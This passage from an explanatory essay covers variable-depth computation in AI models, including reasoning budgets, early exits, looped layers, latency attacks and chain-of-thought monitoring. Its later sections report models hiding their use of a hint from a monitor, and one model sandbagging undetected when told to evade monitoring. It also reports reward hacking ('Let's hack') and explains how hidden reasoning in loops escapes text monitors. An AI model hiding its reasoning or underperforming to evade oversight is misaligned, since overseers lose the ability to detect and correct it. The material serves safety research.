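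*The Illusion of Thinking* answers these objections in an appendix, which drops the larger River Crossing puzzles and the Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks. The remaining collapses happened well within the length limit. With 8 disks, the first wrong move typically came around move 40 of 255, and the models failed River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11 moves. Removing randomness from DeepSeek-R1's choice of tokens did not prevent the collapse.

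Claude 3.7 Sonnet's error rate per move must have grown with the size of the puzzle. A small, constant error rate would also produce a sharp fall, since a model with 99% accuracy per move would complete 31 moves 73% of the time and 255 moves only 8% of the time. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect with 5 disks, which take 31 moves, and a model that rarely makes a mistake in 31 moves should not usually make one by move 40 of a longer puzzle.

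The two sides' main findings are compatible. A model can know the method, as Lawsen's programs suggest, and still fail to carry out hundreds of moves without a mistake. When Shojaee and colleagues put the algorithm in the prompt, accuracy still collapsed at about the same puzzle size. The drop in thinking tokens is harder to interpret, because it may be a failure to use the available budget or a sensible cutback if more reasoning would not lead to a solution. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) repeated two of the puzzles. Breaking the Hanoi task into smaller parts worked up to about seven disks but not with eight or more, according to the news site The Decoder.

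Later models solve harder problems before they fail. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine kinds of puzzle at increasing difficulty. Claude 3.7 Sonnet typically failed between levels 1 and 3 on the more demanding ones, while GPT-5 Pro reached level 5 or 6 on most. In *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol solved all ten problems at a depth of 15 without tools and Claude Opus 4.8 solved six, but both collapsed at much greater depths. Letting them write and run code largely prevented the collapse. For long, exact procedures, writing a program is therefore a better use of tokens than writing more reasoning.

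### Answers under a deadline

Some users cannot wait for a model to finish reasoning, so the accuracy of its answer partway through matters. In *Shorter Reasoning, Earlier Answers?*, Carlon, Ginis and Algaba (2026) interrupted models during their reasoning and recorded the answers they would give at that point, which is a forced exit applied to written reasoning. On a broad set of exam questions, Qwen3-14B got 50.4% right with no reasoning, 60.0% after 512 tokens, 70.8% after 2,048 and 76.6% after 8,192, compared with 76.8% when it was not interrupted.

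They then let OpenAI's gpt-oss models finish at low or medium effort, and cut off a high-effort run on the same question at the same length. The lower-effort answers were 14.5 to 26.3 percentage points more accurate. Because the cutoff was set where the lower-effort run stopped, this doesn't show that low-effort reasoning is better token for token. At a fixed limit of 512 tokens, most of the advantage came from questions on which only the lower-effort run had finished. When neither run had finished, the differences were small and inconsistent. High effort could also be more accurate when it was allowed to finish.

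Finishing early makes overconfident mistakes more common. In between 21% and 36% of the completed lower-effort answers, the model gave the correct option a probability below one in 10,000, compared with at most 12% of the interrupted high-effort answers. A rule that accepts confident answers would accept many of these mistakes.

Carlon and colleagues found that telling Qwen3-14B its token limit helped little. Its reasoning became 12% to 17% shorter, but the length hardly depended on the limit they announced. Asking the model to be concise and give a usable answer early worked better, raising accuracy at 512 tokens from 59.7% to 63.5%. At 2,048 tokens the benefit was uncertain.

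### Whether reasoning length adds up

If a model adjusted its reasoning to the work required, two unrelated questions asked together should take about as many tokens as the two asked separately. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *When Reasoning Meets Its Laws*, tested eleven models on 250 pairs of maths problems from different subjects. They measured

deviation = average of |C(A and B) − C(A) − C(B)| ÷ average of (C(A) + C(B)),

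where C is the average number of thinking tokens. If A takes 1,000 tokens, B takes 2,000 and the pair takes 2,000, the deviation is 1,000/3,000, or 0.33. The models scored between 0.32 and 0.53. Two models that earlier work had trained to control their reasoning length, AdaptThink and Thinkless, were no exception.

Even a perfectly consistent model would show some deviation, because eight samples per question give only a rough average. But the failure also appears in individual cases. DeepSeek-R1 used 1,197 tokens on a squaring problem and 817 on a problem that required a sum and then the same kind of squaring, and it was more accurate on the second problem.

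A simpler test required the same models to repeat one operation between 1 and 30 times. In ten of the eleven models, ranking the questions by thinking tokens gave almost the same order as ranking them by number of repetitions. Reasoning length can therefore rank versions of one problem by difficulty, even if it doesn't consistently measure work across different problems.

Zhang, Sun and colleagues also trained four models on correct solutions chosen so that the lengths added up, which raised average accuracy on six benchmarks by 3.2 to 5.0 points. Training on randomly chosen correct solutions from the same teacher raised it by 1.7 to 3.0 points, so the choice of lengths accounts for between one and three points of the improvement.

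Hu and Wang (2026), in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, gave two gpt-oss models six kinds of reasoning task for which human response times were available. Within each task, the models wrote more on the items that took people longer, with correlations between 0.24 and 0.91. The models also wrote more tokens for harder versions of arithmetic problems, with more digits or a carry, in 47 of 48 comparisons. This is evidence against the criticism that such models write at length out of habit, even for 2 + 2.

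The effort setting barely affected the correlations. Hu and Wang conclude that training fixes how a model distributes its reasoning and that the setting only caps the total. The evidence for this is weak, because the setting hardly changed the length of reasoning on arithmetic and had only modest effects elsewhere. On Carlon and colleagues' harder questions, the same models often stopped much sooner at lower effort.

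### When extra steps pay

Extra reasoning can help only if too little reasoning is what limits performance. In *Bench the Weights*, Faro, Lopardo and colleagues (2026) had agents repair neural networks whose weights had been deliberately altered. On a subset of nine problems, Gemini 4 Neon recovered 25% of the lost performance with a 25-minute time limit and 83% with a two-hour limit. The reasoning effort setting had no consistent effect, because the agents lacked time to test their repairs and longer reasoning did not make up for that.

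The model also has to be able to use the extra steps. In *CLASHarness* (2026), a test of agents that operate computers, moving from low to high effort raised Claude Sonnet 5's pass rate by 7.0 points, made no clear difference to Claude Opus 5's, and lowered Gemini 3.5 Flash's by 10.5 points. Higher effort led to more actions, and the test allowed only 20, so some runs ended before the work was done. *TuringSpace* (2026) compared ten models on interactive visual puzzles at medium effort. The more successful models wrote less overall but devoted a larger share of their thinking to the hardest puzzles, while weaker ones thought for almost as long on easy puzzles as on hard ones.

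To decide whether to stop or continue, a model needs information about how its work is going. In Sun and colleagues' study, task descriptions didn't give the models enough information to decide well. Letting a model continue doesn't reliably correct an early mistake either. When Carlon and colleagues had Qwen3-14B continue from reasoning that pointed to a wrong answer, it reached the right one in 27% to 38% of cases, compared with 20% to 30% if it answered at once. In 36% to 56% of cases it kept its original wrong answer. A failed outside check can trigger a new attempt. Software agents can often get such a check by running tests, but for many other questions the user has nothing to compare the answer with.

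## What variable depth does to predictability

A network with a fixed number of layers does the same amount of work on every input of a given length, so an operator can measure that work once and plan around it. When the depth depends partly on the input, past measurements give only an average, which may not hold for new inputs. The answers are also harder to predict, because the same weights can give different answers at different depths.

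### Inputs that use up every step

In *A Panda?*, Hong, Kaya and colleagues (2020) tested whether tiny changes to images could cancel the computation savings from early exits in image classifiers. They scored how well each network used its exits, from 0 if every image went to the last layer to nearly 1 if most left very early. On small photographs, one network's score fell from 0.77 to 0.01, and its accuracy fell from 88% to 13%. Another version of the changes lowered the score to 0.02 but left accuracy at 81%, so a monitor that checks only the answers could miss the slowdown.

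Changes designed only to cause wrong answers often reduced depth instead, because the network gave those wrong answers with high confidence and exited even earlier. Training on the slowdown images helped only partly. It raised the score under attack to 0.44, but accuracy on ordinary images fell from 89% to 72%.

In a fixed stack of layers, the worst input takes about as much computation as running the full network. Written reasoning has a much higher limit. If a typical answer takes 500 thinking tokens and the limit is 32,000, the worst case uses 64 times as many tokens as the typical one. In *OverThink*, Kumar, Roh and colleagues (2025) studied models that read web pages and other outside material, which a third party can tamper with. Tampered material increased reasoning by up to 46 times on one set of reading questions and up to 12 times on a set that requires several steps of inference,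 while the answers stayed correct. Users may notice only a delay, since many services hide the reasoning and charge a flat fee.

A slower model doesn't always make the whole system fail. Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses*, give a simple formula for stages that run one after another:

slowdown of the whole system = 1 + f × (A − 1),

where f is the slowed stage's usual share of the running time and A is how many times slower it becomes. If a classifier takes 20% of the time and becomes five times slower, the whole system takes 1.8 times as long and still meets a deadline set at twice the usual time. In a chatbot, the language model takes most of the time, so there is little such dilution.

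The most reliable remedy for prompts designed to prolong reasoning is a hard limit on steps or tokens, which works without having to recognise them. Filters that try to detect these prompts are weaker. Gu and colleagues cite a test in which such prompts got past the detectors more than 98% of the time.

### Simple prompts that draw long reasoning

Reasoning can also run far too long without an attacker. *DNR Bench* (Bamgbose, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026) contains 150 prompts that look complicated but need only a short reply. Some are questions about a document that doesn't exist, and others lack the information needed to answer them. On a sample of 25 prompts, people averaged 82% correct and usually wrote 20 words or fewer. Reasoning models produced up to 70 times as many tokens as GPT-4o, an ordinary language model.

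A 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model identified a contradiction in a recipe problem early in its output, then generated more than 29,000 tokens trying to resolve it. The recipe uses 200 ml of milk, with 60% in the batter and the rest split equally between the frosting and the glaze. That leaves 40 ml for each, but the prompt also states that the frosting uses 70 ml.

GPT-4o's length is a convenient baseline rather than the true minimum, and GPT-4o handled only 42% of the unanswerable questions correctly. Adding instructions about such traps reduced the reasoning models' excess to between 2 and 20 times GPT-4o's length. But the instructions also lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 84% to 8% on prompts that end with an ordinary question after a long, irrelevant introduction. In the cases that Bamgbose and colleagues examined, the model no longer answered the final question.

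### Thresholds on unfamiliar data

A confidence threshold works only if confidence means roughly the same thing on new inputs as on the inputs used to tune the threshold. *Understanding the Robustness of Multi-Exit Models under Common Corruptions* (Mehra, Seto and colleagues, 2022) tested early-exit classifiers on images with visual defects absent from their training data. The networks' confidence became less accurate, so more images left before the first exit that would have classified them correctly. Networks also more often classified an image correctly at one exit and wrongly at a later one. Raising the threshold reduced the first problem but worsened the second. Training on more varied images reduced both.

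Dong, Qin and Shah (2026), in *When Does Learning to Stop Help?*, found much larger failures in written reasoning. In one example, Qwen3-32B was asked for a person's age in ten years. It answered 112 when interrupted after 256 tokens, 119 after 384, and the correct 109 from 512 onwards. A rule that stops at 256 tokens therefore gives a wrong answer to a question that full reasoning gets right.

Dong and colleagues calibrated two kinds of rule to lose at most 5% of questions. One gives every question the same token budget, and the other uses a small classifier whose inputs are the confidence and stability of provisional answers. They then applied both rules to a different set of questions with the same model, for 44 pairs of tasks.

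| | Fixed budget | Learned rule |
|---|---|---|
| Highest average loss on the original task | 3.4% | 3.6% |
| Pairs with a loss above 5% on the new task | 18 of 44 | 18 of 44 |
| Highest loss on the new task | 50.8% | 45.0% |
| Highest average loss after recalibration | 3.4% | 3.6% |

Although the learned rule adapts to each question, it missed the target as often as the fixed budget did. Most failures occurred when a rule was moved from a task with short reasoning to one with longer reasoning. Rules moved in the other direction usually met the target but used more tokens than necessary. In that direction, the fixed budget saved 6.7% of tokens on average, while one calibrated for the new task would have saved 24.3%.

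Recalibration needs at least 59 questions with known answers to show with 95% confidence that the rule loses fewer than 5% of questions in the long run. Even 59 is enough only if the rule loses none of them, which a rule with a 5% loss rate has a 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.8%, chance of doing. Dong and colleagues also recommend regular audits that run full reasoning on a labelled sample of requests.

The guarantees of CALM and SAFE-KD, like that of Dong and colleagues, no longer apply when the data change, and the calculation does not detect the change. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) extends one kind of guarantee to changed data by giving more weight to calibration examples that are more common in the new data. The operator has to know or estimate how much more common they are, and large differences may require many more calibration examples.

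Some guarantees also assume that errors rise steadily as a model exits earlier. *Controlling the Risk of Corrupted Contexts for Language Models via Early-Exiting* (2025) reports that this assumption often fails when prompts contain misleading material. Later layers sometimes turned a right answer into a wrong one, and exiting early prevented this. Dong and colleagues' calibration method does not need the assumption.

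Even a valid guarantee may cover the wrong quantity. *Revelation Control* (2026) points out that limiting how often early stopping changes a decision doesn't limit the harm from each change. If 1% of decisions change, the expected loss per decision is one cent when each change costs $1, but $100 when each change costs $10,000.

### Inputs that share a batch

When tokens compete for a fixed number of places, an input's computation can depend on which other inputs the server processes with it. Suppose a step has room for two tokens and a user's tokens score 0.7 and 0.4. The user gets one place if another user's tokens score 0.6 and 0.3, but none if they score 0.9 and 0.8.

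In some mixture-of-experts models, the computation an input gets can depend on the other inputs in its batch. *Scaling Vision with Sparse Mixture of Experts* (2021) notes that tokens from all images in a batch compete, so different images may get different amounts of computation. *Stealing User Prompts from Mixture of Experts* (2024) states that without mixture-of-experts layers, the inputs in a batch cannot affect one another's computations. Mixture-of-Depths ranks tokens only within one text, which avoids competition between users.

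Early exits create the same dependence if a whole batch has to exit together, as under the majority vote that Liu and colleagues tested. The vote cut accuracy on school maths from 21.6% to 3.2%.

DREX addresses this by letting each token follow its own exit decision. This restored accuracy to 20.8%, but outputs still differed between batches and single requests. On the same text, exit decisions in batches of 64 matched those for single requests on at least 99.7% of tokens. The rest were so close to the threshold that rounding could change them. Because each token affects the ones after it, only about 70% of whole documents matched, compared with 84% to 88% for the model without early exits. With software that performs the arithmetic identically at every batch size, all 20,055 exit decisions in one test matched. SkipDecode goes further by using a fixed schedule that sets the exit layer by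 token position alone.

Depth can also change when several questions share one prompt. Srivastava, Bidhan and colleagues (2025) found in *Reasoning Under Constraint* that grouping questions cut reasoning from 2,950 tokens to 710 on average while preserving or improving accuracy. In an example from *DRQA* (2025), three questions took 648 tokens together and 1,205 separately. A token estimate based on single questions can therefore be far too high for grouped ones.

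### What response time reveals

If harder inputs take longer, anyone who can time the responses learns something about the inputs. When response time depends only on the number of steps and there are *k* possible step counts, timing one response reveals at most log₂ *k* bits. A model with four possible step counts per token could reveal up to two bits per token if each token can be timed.

Gu and colleagues describe a related leak in servers that draft several tokens and then check them together. Packet sizes showed how many drafted tokens the model had accepted, which let observers identify queries with more than 90% accuracy. *Weaponizing the Exit* (2026) reports that a tampered network can also leak private information about an input through its choice of exit.

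Making every response take the same time would remove most of the timing signal, but it would also remove the benefit of faster answers. A compromise is to round response times up. If reasoning can take any length up to 16,000 tokens, its duration can reveal about 14 bits. Delaying each response to match the next multiple of 1,000 tokens leaves 16 possible durations, or 4 bits. The server only waits, so this needs no extra computation. Small differences can remain, since memory access and other requests also affect timing.

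### Testing at one depth and deploying at another

A model with four possible loop counts and three effort settings has 12 fixed combinations, so a developer can test them all. But if each of 100 tokens can take its own number of loops, there are 4¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁶⁰, possible sequences of depths. The developer then has to test a sample of the depths that the deployed stopping rule produces.

A token limit can reverse a comparison between models. When Bamgbose and colleagues allowed 1,000 tokens and gave instructions about the traps, o3-mini scored at most 12% in any category, far below GPT-4o in most of them. Without the limit, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 beat GPT-4o on average. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) tested six models with budgets from 1,000 tokens upwards and found that accuracy fell at very different rates as the budget shrank. The drop tended to be smaller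 for models that normally wrote less.

Bamgbose and colleagues also ran the gpt-oss models at three effort settings. Several categories test a form of honesty, because a correct response must acknowledge that a source doesn't exist or that the model cannot answer.

| Type of prompt | 20B: low | Medium | High | 120B: low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonexistent source | 80% | 80% | 80% | 88% | 80% | 88% |
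| Irrelevant introduction | 80% | 88% | 76% | 72% | 76% | 88% |
| Contradictory arithmetic | 4% | 8% | 8% | 24% | 16% | 16% |
| Redundant question | 12% | 0% | 4% | 20% | 20% | 28% |
| Unanswerable question | 2% | 2% | 0% | 14% | 16% | 12% |

Higher effort helped in some rows and hurt in others. Most categories have 25 prompts, so one prompt changes a score by four points, and most of these differences could be due to chance. The failure to recognise unanswerable questions is much clearer and appears at every setting.

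Clearer evidence is also mixed. In HalluWorld, thinking reduced one kind of error but increased another. Less depth was safer for Claude Sonnet 4's statements about its own preservation and for Kaya and colleagues' backdoored network.

A token limit can also disable a safety check. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) used o3, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro to judge whether 100 prompts were safe. A limit of 500 tokens was enough, but with a limit of 16, all three models used every token on hidden reasoning and returned empty answers. The test system treated empty answers as unsafe, but a system that treated them as safe would have let every harmful prompt through.

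### Hard caps and logged depth

The argument that operators can govern variable depth relies on two simple tools, a limit on steps and a record of how many steps each input took. Gu and colleagues distinguish four kinds of control over reasoning length by what each guarantees.

| Control | Guarantee |
|---|---|
| Hard limit on tokens | Reasoning never exceeds the limit |
| Calibrated stopping rule | A statistical bound on risk, under stated assumptions |
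| Training for shorter reasoning | None, though tests show shorter reasoning |
| Request in the prompt | None |

Asking for shorter reasoning in the prompt is especially unreliable. When Srivastava and colleagues asked models to think in no more than 100 tokens, the models either ignored the request or became less accurate. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) also found that a budget in the prompt did not control reasoning length, and recommends capping the tokens or forcing the reasoning to end.

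A calibrated fixed budget can also save nearly as many tokens as a learned rule. Across Dong and colleagues' 15 combinations of model and task, the fixed budget saved 20.5% of tokens on average and the learned rule saved 22.7%. The fixed budget was better at shortening the slowest responses. On a broad set of exam questions, 90% of responses finished within 48 seconds with the fixed budget, 63 seconds with the learned rule, and 139 seconds with full reasoning.

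A limit on reasoning cuts off legitimate hard questions along with wasteful reasoning. Separate limits on each part of an agent's work also don't usefully limit the total. An agent that may use 10,000 tokens per call can still use 500,000 over 50 calls. *Bounded Autonomy* (2026) addresses this with one limit for the whole run. A host program grants tokens to each part of the agent's work from a shared pool, and retrying or renaming a task doesn't increase its share. If a request would break the limit, the host rejects it and records the reason instead of silently shortening the work.

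Recording how many steps a model spends on each input gives operators a signal that a fixed-depth network cannot provide. Hong and colleagues suggest flagging users whose inputs continue past the early exits more often than normal. If 5% of ordinary images go beyond the first exit, a user with 40 such images out of 100 would stand out. But this method could flag an innocent user who asks about a web page that someone else tampered with to cause extra reasoning. A useful log would therefore also record which outside material the model read.

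## What variable depth does to inspection

A log of step counts records how much a model computed, but an operator who wants to know what it computed needs the intermediate results. These are readable text if the model uses its extra steps to generate thinking tokens, but if it runs more loops instead, they are lists of thousands of numbers that someone has to decode first.

### Why written reasoning is useful to an observer

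Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that written reasoning, or chain of thought, gives developers a rare view of a model's intentions. A monitor, usually another language model, reads the text and flags suspicious passages so the operator can block or review an action. Monitoring has worked in practice. Models about to exploit a flaw in a task have written "Let's hack", and one model wrote that it was transferring money because of instructions on a website.

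The argument is strongest for tasks that a model can't do without writing. In an ordinary transformer, a late layer's result can reach an early layer only as a token, so any long enough chain of dependent steps has to pass through the text. If a plan for sabotage takes 500 steps in sequence and the model can perform 100 per token, it has to write at least four tokens along the way. It will probably use words in their normal sense, since it learned language from people. The argument is weaker where it relies on models writing out reasoning they don't need to write out. They often do this, but only out of habit, which a model could lose.

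If loops let a model perform 500 steps per token, it can fit a plan of that length into one pass without writing any of it in the text. Korbak and colleagues therefore list looped models such as Huginn among the threats to monitoring. Another threat is a penalty on length, which may lead a model to leave out important steps. Many methods for teaching models when to think use such penalties.

*Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) distinguishes three ways monitoring can fail: the text lacks the relevant information, the text contains it in a form that nobody can follow, or the monitor misreads a clear text. Moving reasoning into loops causes the first kind of failure, which a better monitor cannot fix. Training a model to be easier to monitor helped, though it is unclear how well the gains last through further training.

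### Do loops make the text less informative?

Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026), in *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*, tested this on Ouro. In most of their tasks, the prompt includes the correct answer as the user's guess, and a monitor checks whether the written reasoning admits relying on it. The score is

monitorability = share of right answers that the monitor flags ÷ share that the guess must have caused,

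with a maximum of 1. If a model is right 80% of the time with the guess and 20% without it, the guess must account for at least 60/80, or 75%, of the right answers. A monitor that flags 60% of them scores 0.8.

When the smaller Ouro model was instructed to hide its use of the guess, increasing the number of loops from four to eight lowered the score from 77.9% to 41.8% on logic puzzles, from 40.8% to 23.6% on science and from 54.4% to 43.6% on engineering. The score did not fall consistently on the other five tasks. Neither lower accuracy nor shorter text explained the drops. On one logic puzzle, the reasoning used the guess in 22 passages at four loops, 6 at six loops and none at eight.

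But Ouro was trained with only four loops, so running it with more may have changed its behaviour in ways that wouldn't appear in a model trained for the larger counts. Nanbeige4.2-3B, which runs its 22 layers twice, averaged 78.8% with the same kind of instruction, while six ordinary models of similar size or depth averaged between 66.2% and 79.3%. This suggests that running the layers twice doesn't necessarily make a model harder to monitor.

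The question became more pressing in September 2026, when *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model…* (Kahn, 2026) described reports that OpenAI had used looped layers in part of GPT-6 Astra. Several researchers worried less about Astra than about other companies copying the technique and taking it further. According to the forum post *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the depth of the company's current models was within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

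Astra is nevertheless harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), it is less likely to write down incriminating information, and when testers told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without being detected. Loops may not be the main cause. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki et al., 2026) found that models reason better without text when their basic predictions improve and after some architecture changes. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can also give models more control over what they write.

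According to the forum post, 32 layers run twice are as deep as 64 layers run once, so there is no obvious reason why the looped layers should be harder to monitor. But a developer can raise the number of loops after training, which is impossible with a fixed stack, so a monitoring test at two loops is weak evidence about how well monitoring would work on the same model at twenty.

Counting loops per token can also understate the hidden depth. Schwethelm and colleagues ran Huginn with a single cache entry per layer, which each loop overwrites. The first loop on a new token then reads results from the last loop on earlier tokens, so information passes from late steps back to early ones without being written as text. With 16 loops of four layers, each token can lengthen this path by as many as 60 layers, or 6,000 over 100 tokens, though a model would still have to learn to use it. Redwood Research,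 an AI safety organisation, proposes that companies disclose how much unwritten reasoning their architectures permit, and has developed a way to measure it.

### Ouro's test of faithfulness

Written reasoning can also give a wrong account of how a model reached its answer, because the model may settle on the answer first and then write a justification. Zhu and colleagues claim that Ouro's loops are a more faithful record than such text. They call a reasoning process faithful if changing an intermediate state would change the answer accordingly.

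Zhu and colleagues' test uses pairs of short questions from the website Quora, and the model has to decide whether both ask the same thing. Many pairs are ambiguous. For comparison, they first trained a linear probe on the reasoning model Qwen3-4B-Thinking. A linear probe predicts something from a weighted sum of a model's internal numbers. Given one pair that the model would call the same and one that it would call different, the probe could tell which was which about 99% of the time. Zhu and colleagues take this to mean that the written reasoning hardly affected the answer.

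Zhu and colleagues then read out Ouro's answer after every loop. Loops 2 and 3 gave the same answer on 551 of 1,000 pairs, and loops 2 and 4 on only 361. From loop 4 onwards, the answer rarely changed between successive loops. They conclude that the loops revise the answer rather than producing a justification for one that was already fixed.

The test supports that conclusion, but it doesn't establish faithfulness by their own definition, because they never changed an intermediate state. They call the test an "observational proxy" and say they cannot manipulate the hidden reasoning, although Curth and colleagues did so in ordinary transformers by copying hidden states from one run into another. The readouts also show only Ouro's provisional answers, not why they change. If a model picked yes or no at random after each loop, its answers from any two loops would differ on half the pairs without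 any reasoning.

Zhu and colleagues also claim that Ouro's early predictions align well with its final ones, and suggest checking early drafts for unsafe content before the user sees anything. The Quora results count against this, because loop 2's answer matched loop 4's only 36% of the time, which is worse than a coin toss on a yes-or-no question. Agreement is much higher on ordinary text. In *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models*, Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues (2026) found that in six of eight looped models, including all four versions of Ouro, the top prediction after the first loop was already the final one for 76% to 89% of generated tokens. However, most tokens are easy to predict, and a safety check may depend on the few hard ones.

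### Decoding the hidden states of looped models

*Latent Chain-of-Thought?* looked for intermediate reasoning steps in Huginn. The researchers gave the model questions such as (9 + 8) × 2, told it to write only the answer, and decoded its hidden state in two ways after every layer of every loop. The "logit lens" applies the output head directly to the hidden state and ranks all the tokens in the vocabulary. The "coda lens" first runs the state through Huginn's two final layers, as the model does after the last loop.

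The table shows the top five tokens for two hidden states, each decoded both ways.

| Hidden state | Logit lens | Coda lens |
|---|---|---|
| After the first layer of the loop | 5, 3, 1, answer, None | answer, answers, tru, clarification, spa |
| After the fourth layer | inc, unity, friendships, igne, impulse | 6, 5, 1, 7, 2 |

An observer using only the logit lens might wrongly conclude that the fourth layer had nothing to do with arithmetic. A decoder can produce nonsense because it doesn't fit the layer.

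The researchers then selected 67 questions that Huginn answered correctly and whose intermediate and final results were different single digits. In 2 × 3 + 1, for example, the intermediate result is 6 and the answer is 7. If the loops worked like written reasoning, 6 should rise in the ranking before 7. Instead, both rose quickly in the first few loops, with the final answer ahead. Around the sixth loop, the intermediate result overtook the final answer in most examples, and this reversal remains unexplained.

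This is only weak evidence against hidden steps, because Huginn could store the 6 in a form that neither lens decodes. Huginn may also take few such steps, since it got only 19% of the full set of arithmetic questions right. On school maths without written working, its accuracy never exceeded 4.9%, even with 256 loops, but it reached at least 24.9% when it wrote out its reasoning. For now, Huginn seems to do most of its multi-step reasoning in text that people can read.

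*A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (Blayney and Arroyo, 2026) offers a partial explanation for the differences between layers. In many looped models, each layer's output settles at its own fixed point, so the hidden state goes through the same cycle in every loop. *From Growing to Looping* (Kapl and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar cycle in how much attention contributes to the hidden state. It therefore makes more sense to compare a layer with itself in another loop than with its neighbours.

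Even at the same layer, a probe trained at one loop may fail at another. Suppose a hidden state has two numbers, and after loop 1 the first number holds the sum 9 + 8 = 17. Loop 2 moves the sum to the second number and puts the product 17 × 2 = 34 in the first. A probe that learned to read the sum from the first number will output 34. A new probe trained at loop 2 would learn to read the sum from the second number.

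Retraining a probe doesn't help if the model's state doesn't contain the information yet. Zhu and colleagues trained probes on Ouro's state at the end of one loop to predict the model's answer after the next, and the predictions were unreliable. The Jacobian lens, a more elaborate decoder, estimates how small changes in a hidden state would affect the output. In earlier work described by Olszowiec and colleagues, it failed at the boundaries between Ouro's loops and worked across only about two loops in Huginn.

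Olszowiec and colleagues avoided poorly fitting decoders by reading each model only at the end of a loop, through its own output layers. Huginn formed its predictions unusually slowly. Only 33% of its tokens had their final top prediction after the first loop, and reaching 90% took 8 to 11 of the 16 loops. The researchers also found that attention heads, the parallel units within an attention layer, kept similar roles across loops. Someone who has worked out what a head does in one loop can therefore expect it to do something similar in the next.

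Hidden states can also be informative without being translated into words. Zhu and colleagues plotted Ouro's hidden states for 100 harmful and 100 harmless questions that all began with "How to". The two groups moved further apart with more loops, and most unsafe answers came from questions near the boundary between them. A monitor could use this separation to detect risky requests, but it reveals how the model represents the request, not any planned action.

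### What changes when the depth varies

Researchers often study a model by comparing its hidden states on two inputs at the same layer. Suppose one input exits after two loops and another after six. At loop 2, the first computation is finished and the second is not. Comparing their final states instead means comparing loop 2 with loop 6, and a probe that works at one may not work at the other. Experiments that copy states between runs have the same problem, because a copied state may arrive at a point in the computation where it isn't useful.

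A skipped step leaves no state to examine. If a safety probe reads layer 24 of 32 and 60% of tokens exit at layer 16, the probe covers only 40% of the tokens. The operator could run the missing layers afterwards, but this would undo the saving in computation and produce states that played no part in choosing those tokens. LayerSkip avoids this gap when it uses its later layers to check tokens drafted by the earlier ones.

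When a language model chooses not to think, a monitor has no reasoning to read. Korbak and colleagues' argument implies that this loss is limited, because the model never had to reveal its reasoning on a task it can do without writing. But some harmful actions may need little reasoning, and on those tasks a text monitor could rely only on the model's habit of writing its reasoning anyway. The monitor also cannot tell whether the model reached a direct answer without reasoning or with hidden reasoning. It should at least read the answer as well as the thinking section, because models trained to skip thinking sometimes reason in the answer instead.

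### Exit depth and forced exits as evidence

An operator who logs where a model stopped can't assume that a late exit means the input was hard. In Moosa and colleagues' experiments, depth rose with difficulty on synthetic tasks but stayed flat on school maths as the questions got harder. Graves's network used extra steps at the spaces between words.

Olszowiec and colleagues ran Ouro for six loops, two more than in training, and found that its exit gate fired 3.2 to 4.1 loops after the top prediction had stopped changing. In LoopUS, a model with up to 20 loops, the delay was 16.6 loops. The exit depth is therefore weak evidence of when the top prediction stopped changing.

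The computation itself also looked much the same on harder problems. In every model, the number of times the top prediction changed differed by less than 0.08 per token between the easiest and hardest of five levels of competition maths. The only reported exception was Huginn on arithmetic, where changes rose from 1.3 to 1.7 per token as the numbers grew from one digit to three. These are averages over many tokens, so they could hide a few tokens with many more changes. Without a separate measure of difficulty, an unusual exit depth is a reason to look at an input more closely, but not evidence that the input was hard.

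Forced exits are more informative because they show the answer at each stage. They work best when the model was trained to predict at every depth, as with Ouro's first four loops. Otherwise, a poor answer may only mean that the output layers cannot use the intermediate state. Interrupting written reasoning has a similar drawback, because demanding an immediate answer changes the model's input and may produce an answer it would not otherwise have given.

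An answer that stays the same from loop to loop can still be wrong, and growing confidence is not a reliable sign that an answer is right. Olszowiec and colleagues tested how well each loop predicted the next token of the prompt, where the correct token is known. In the smaller Ouro model trained for written reasoning, the later loops corrected 7.0% of first predictions but changed 9.1% from right to wrong. The average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy also grew. Across all eight models, an earlier loop predicted the right token on 3% to 11% of occasions when the last loop did not, but a majority vote over the loops never beat the best single loop.

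Forced exits are most useful for narrowing down where to look. If Ouro's answer changes from no to yes between loops 2 and 3, the change happened in one pass through the block. Researchers can then copy individual states from a run with the other answer into that pass and see which ones change the answer back.
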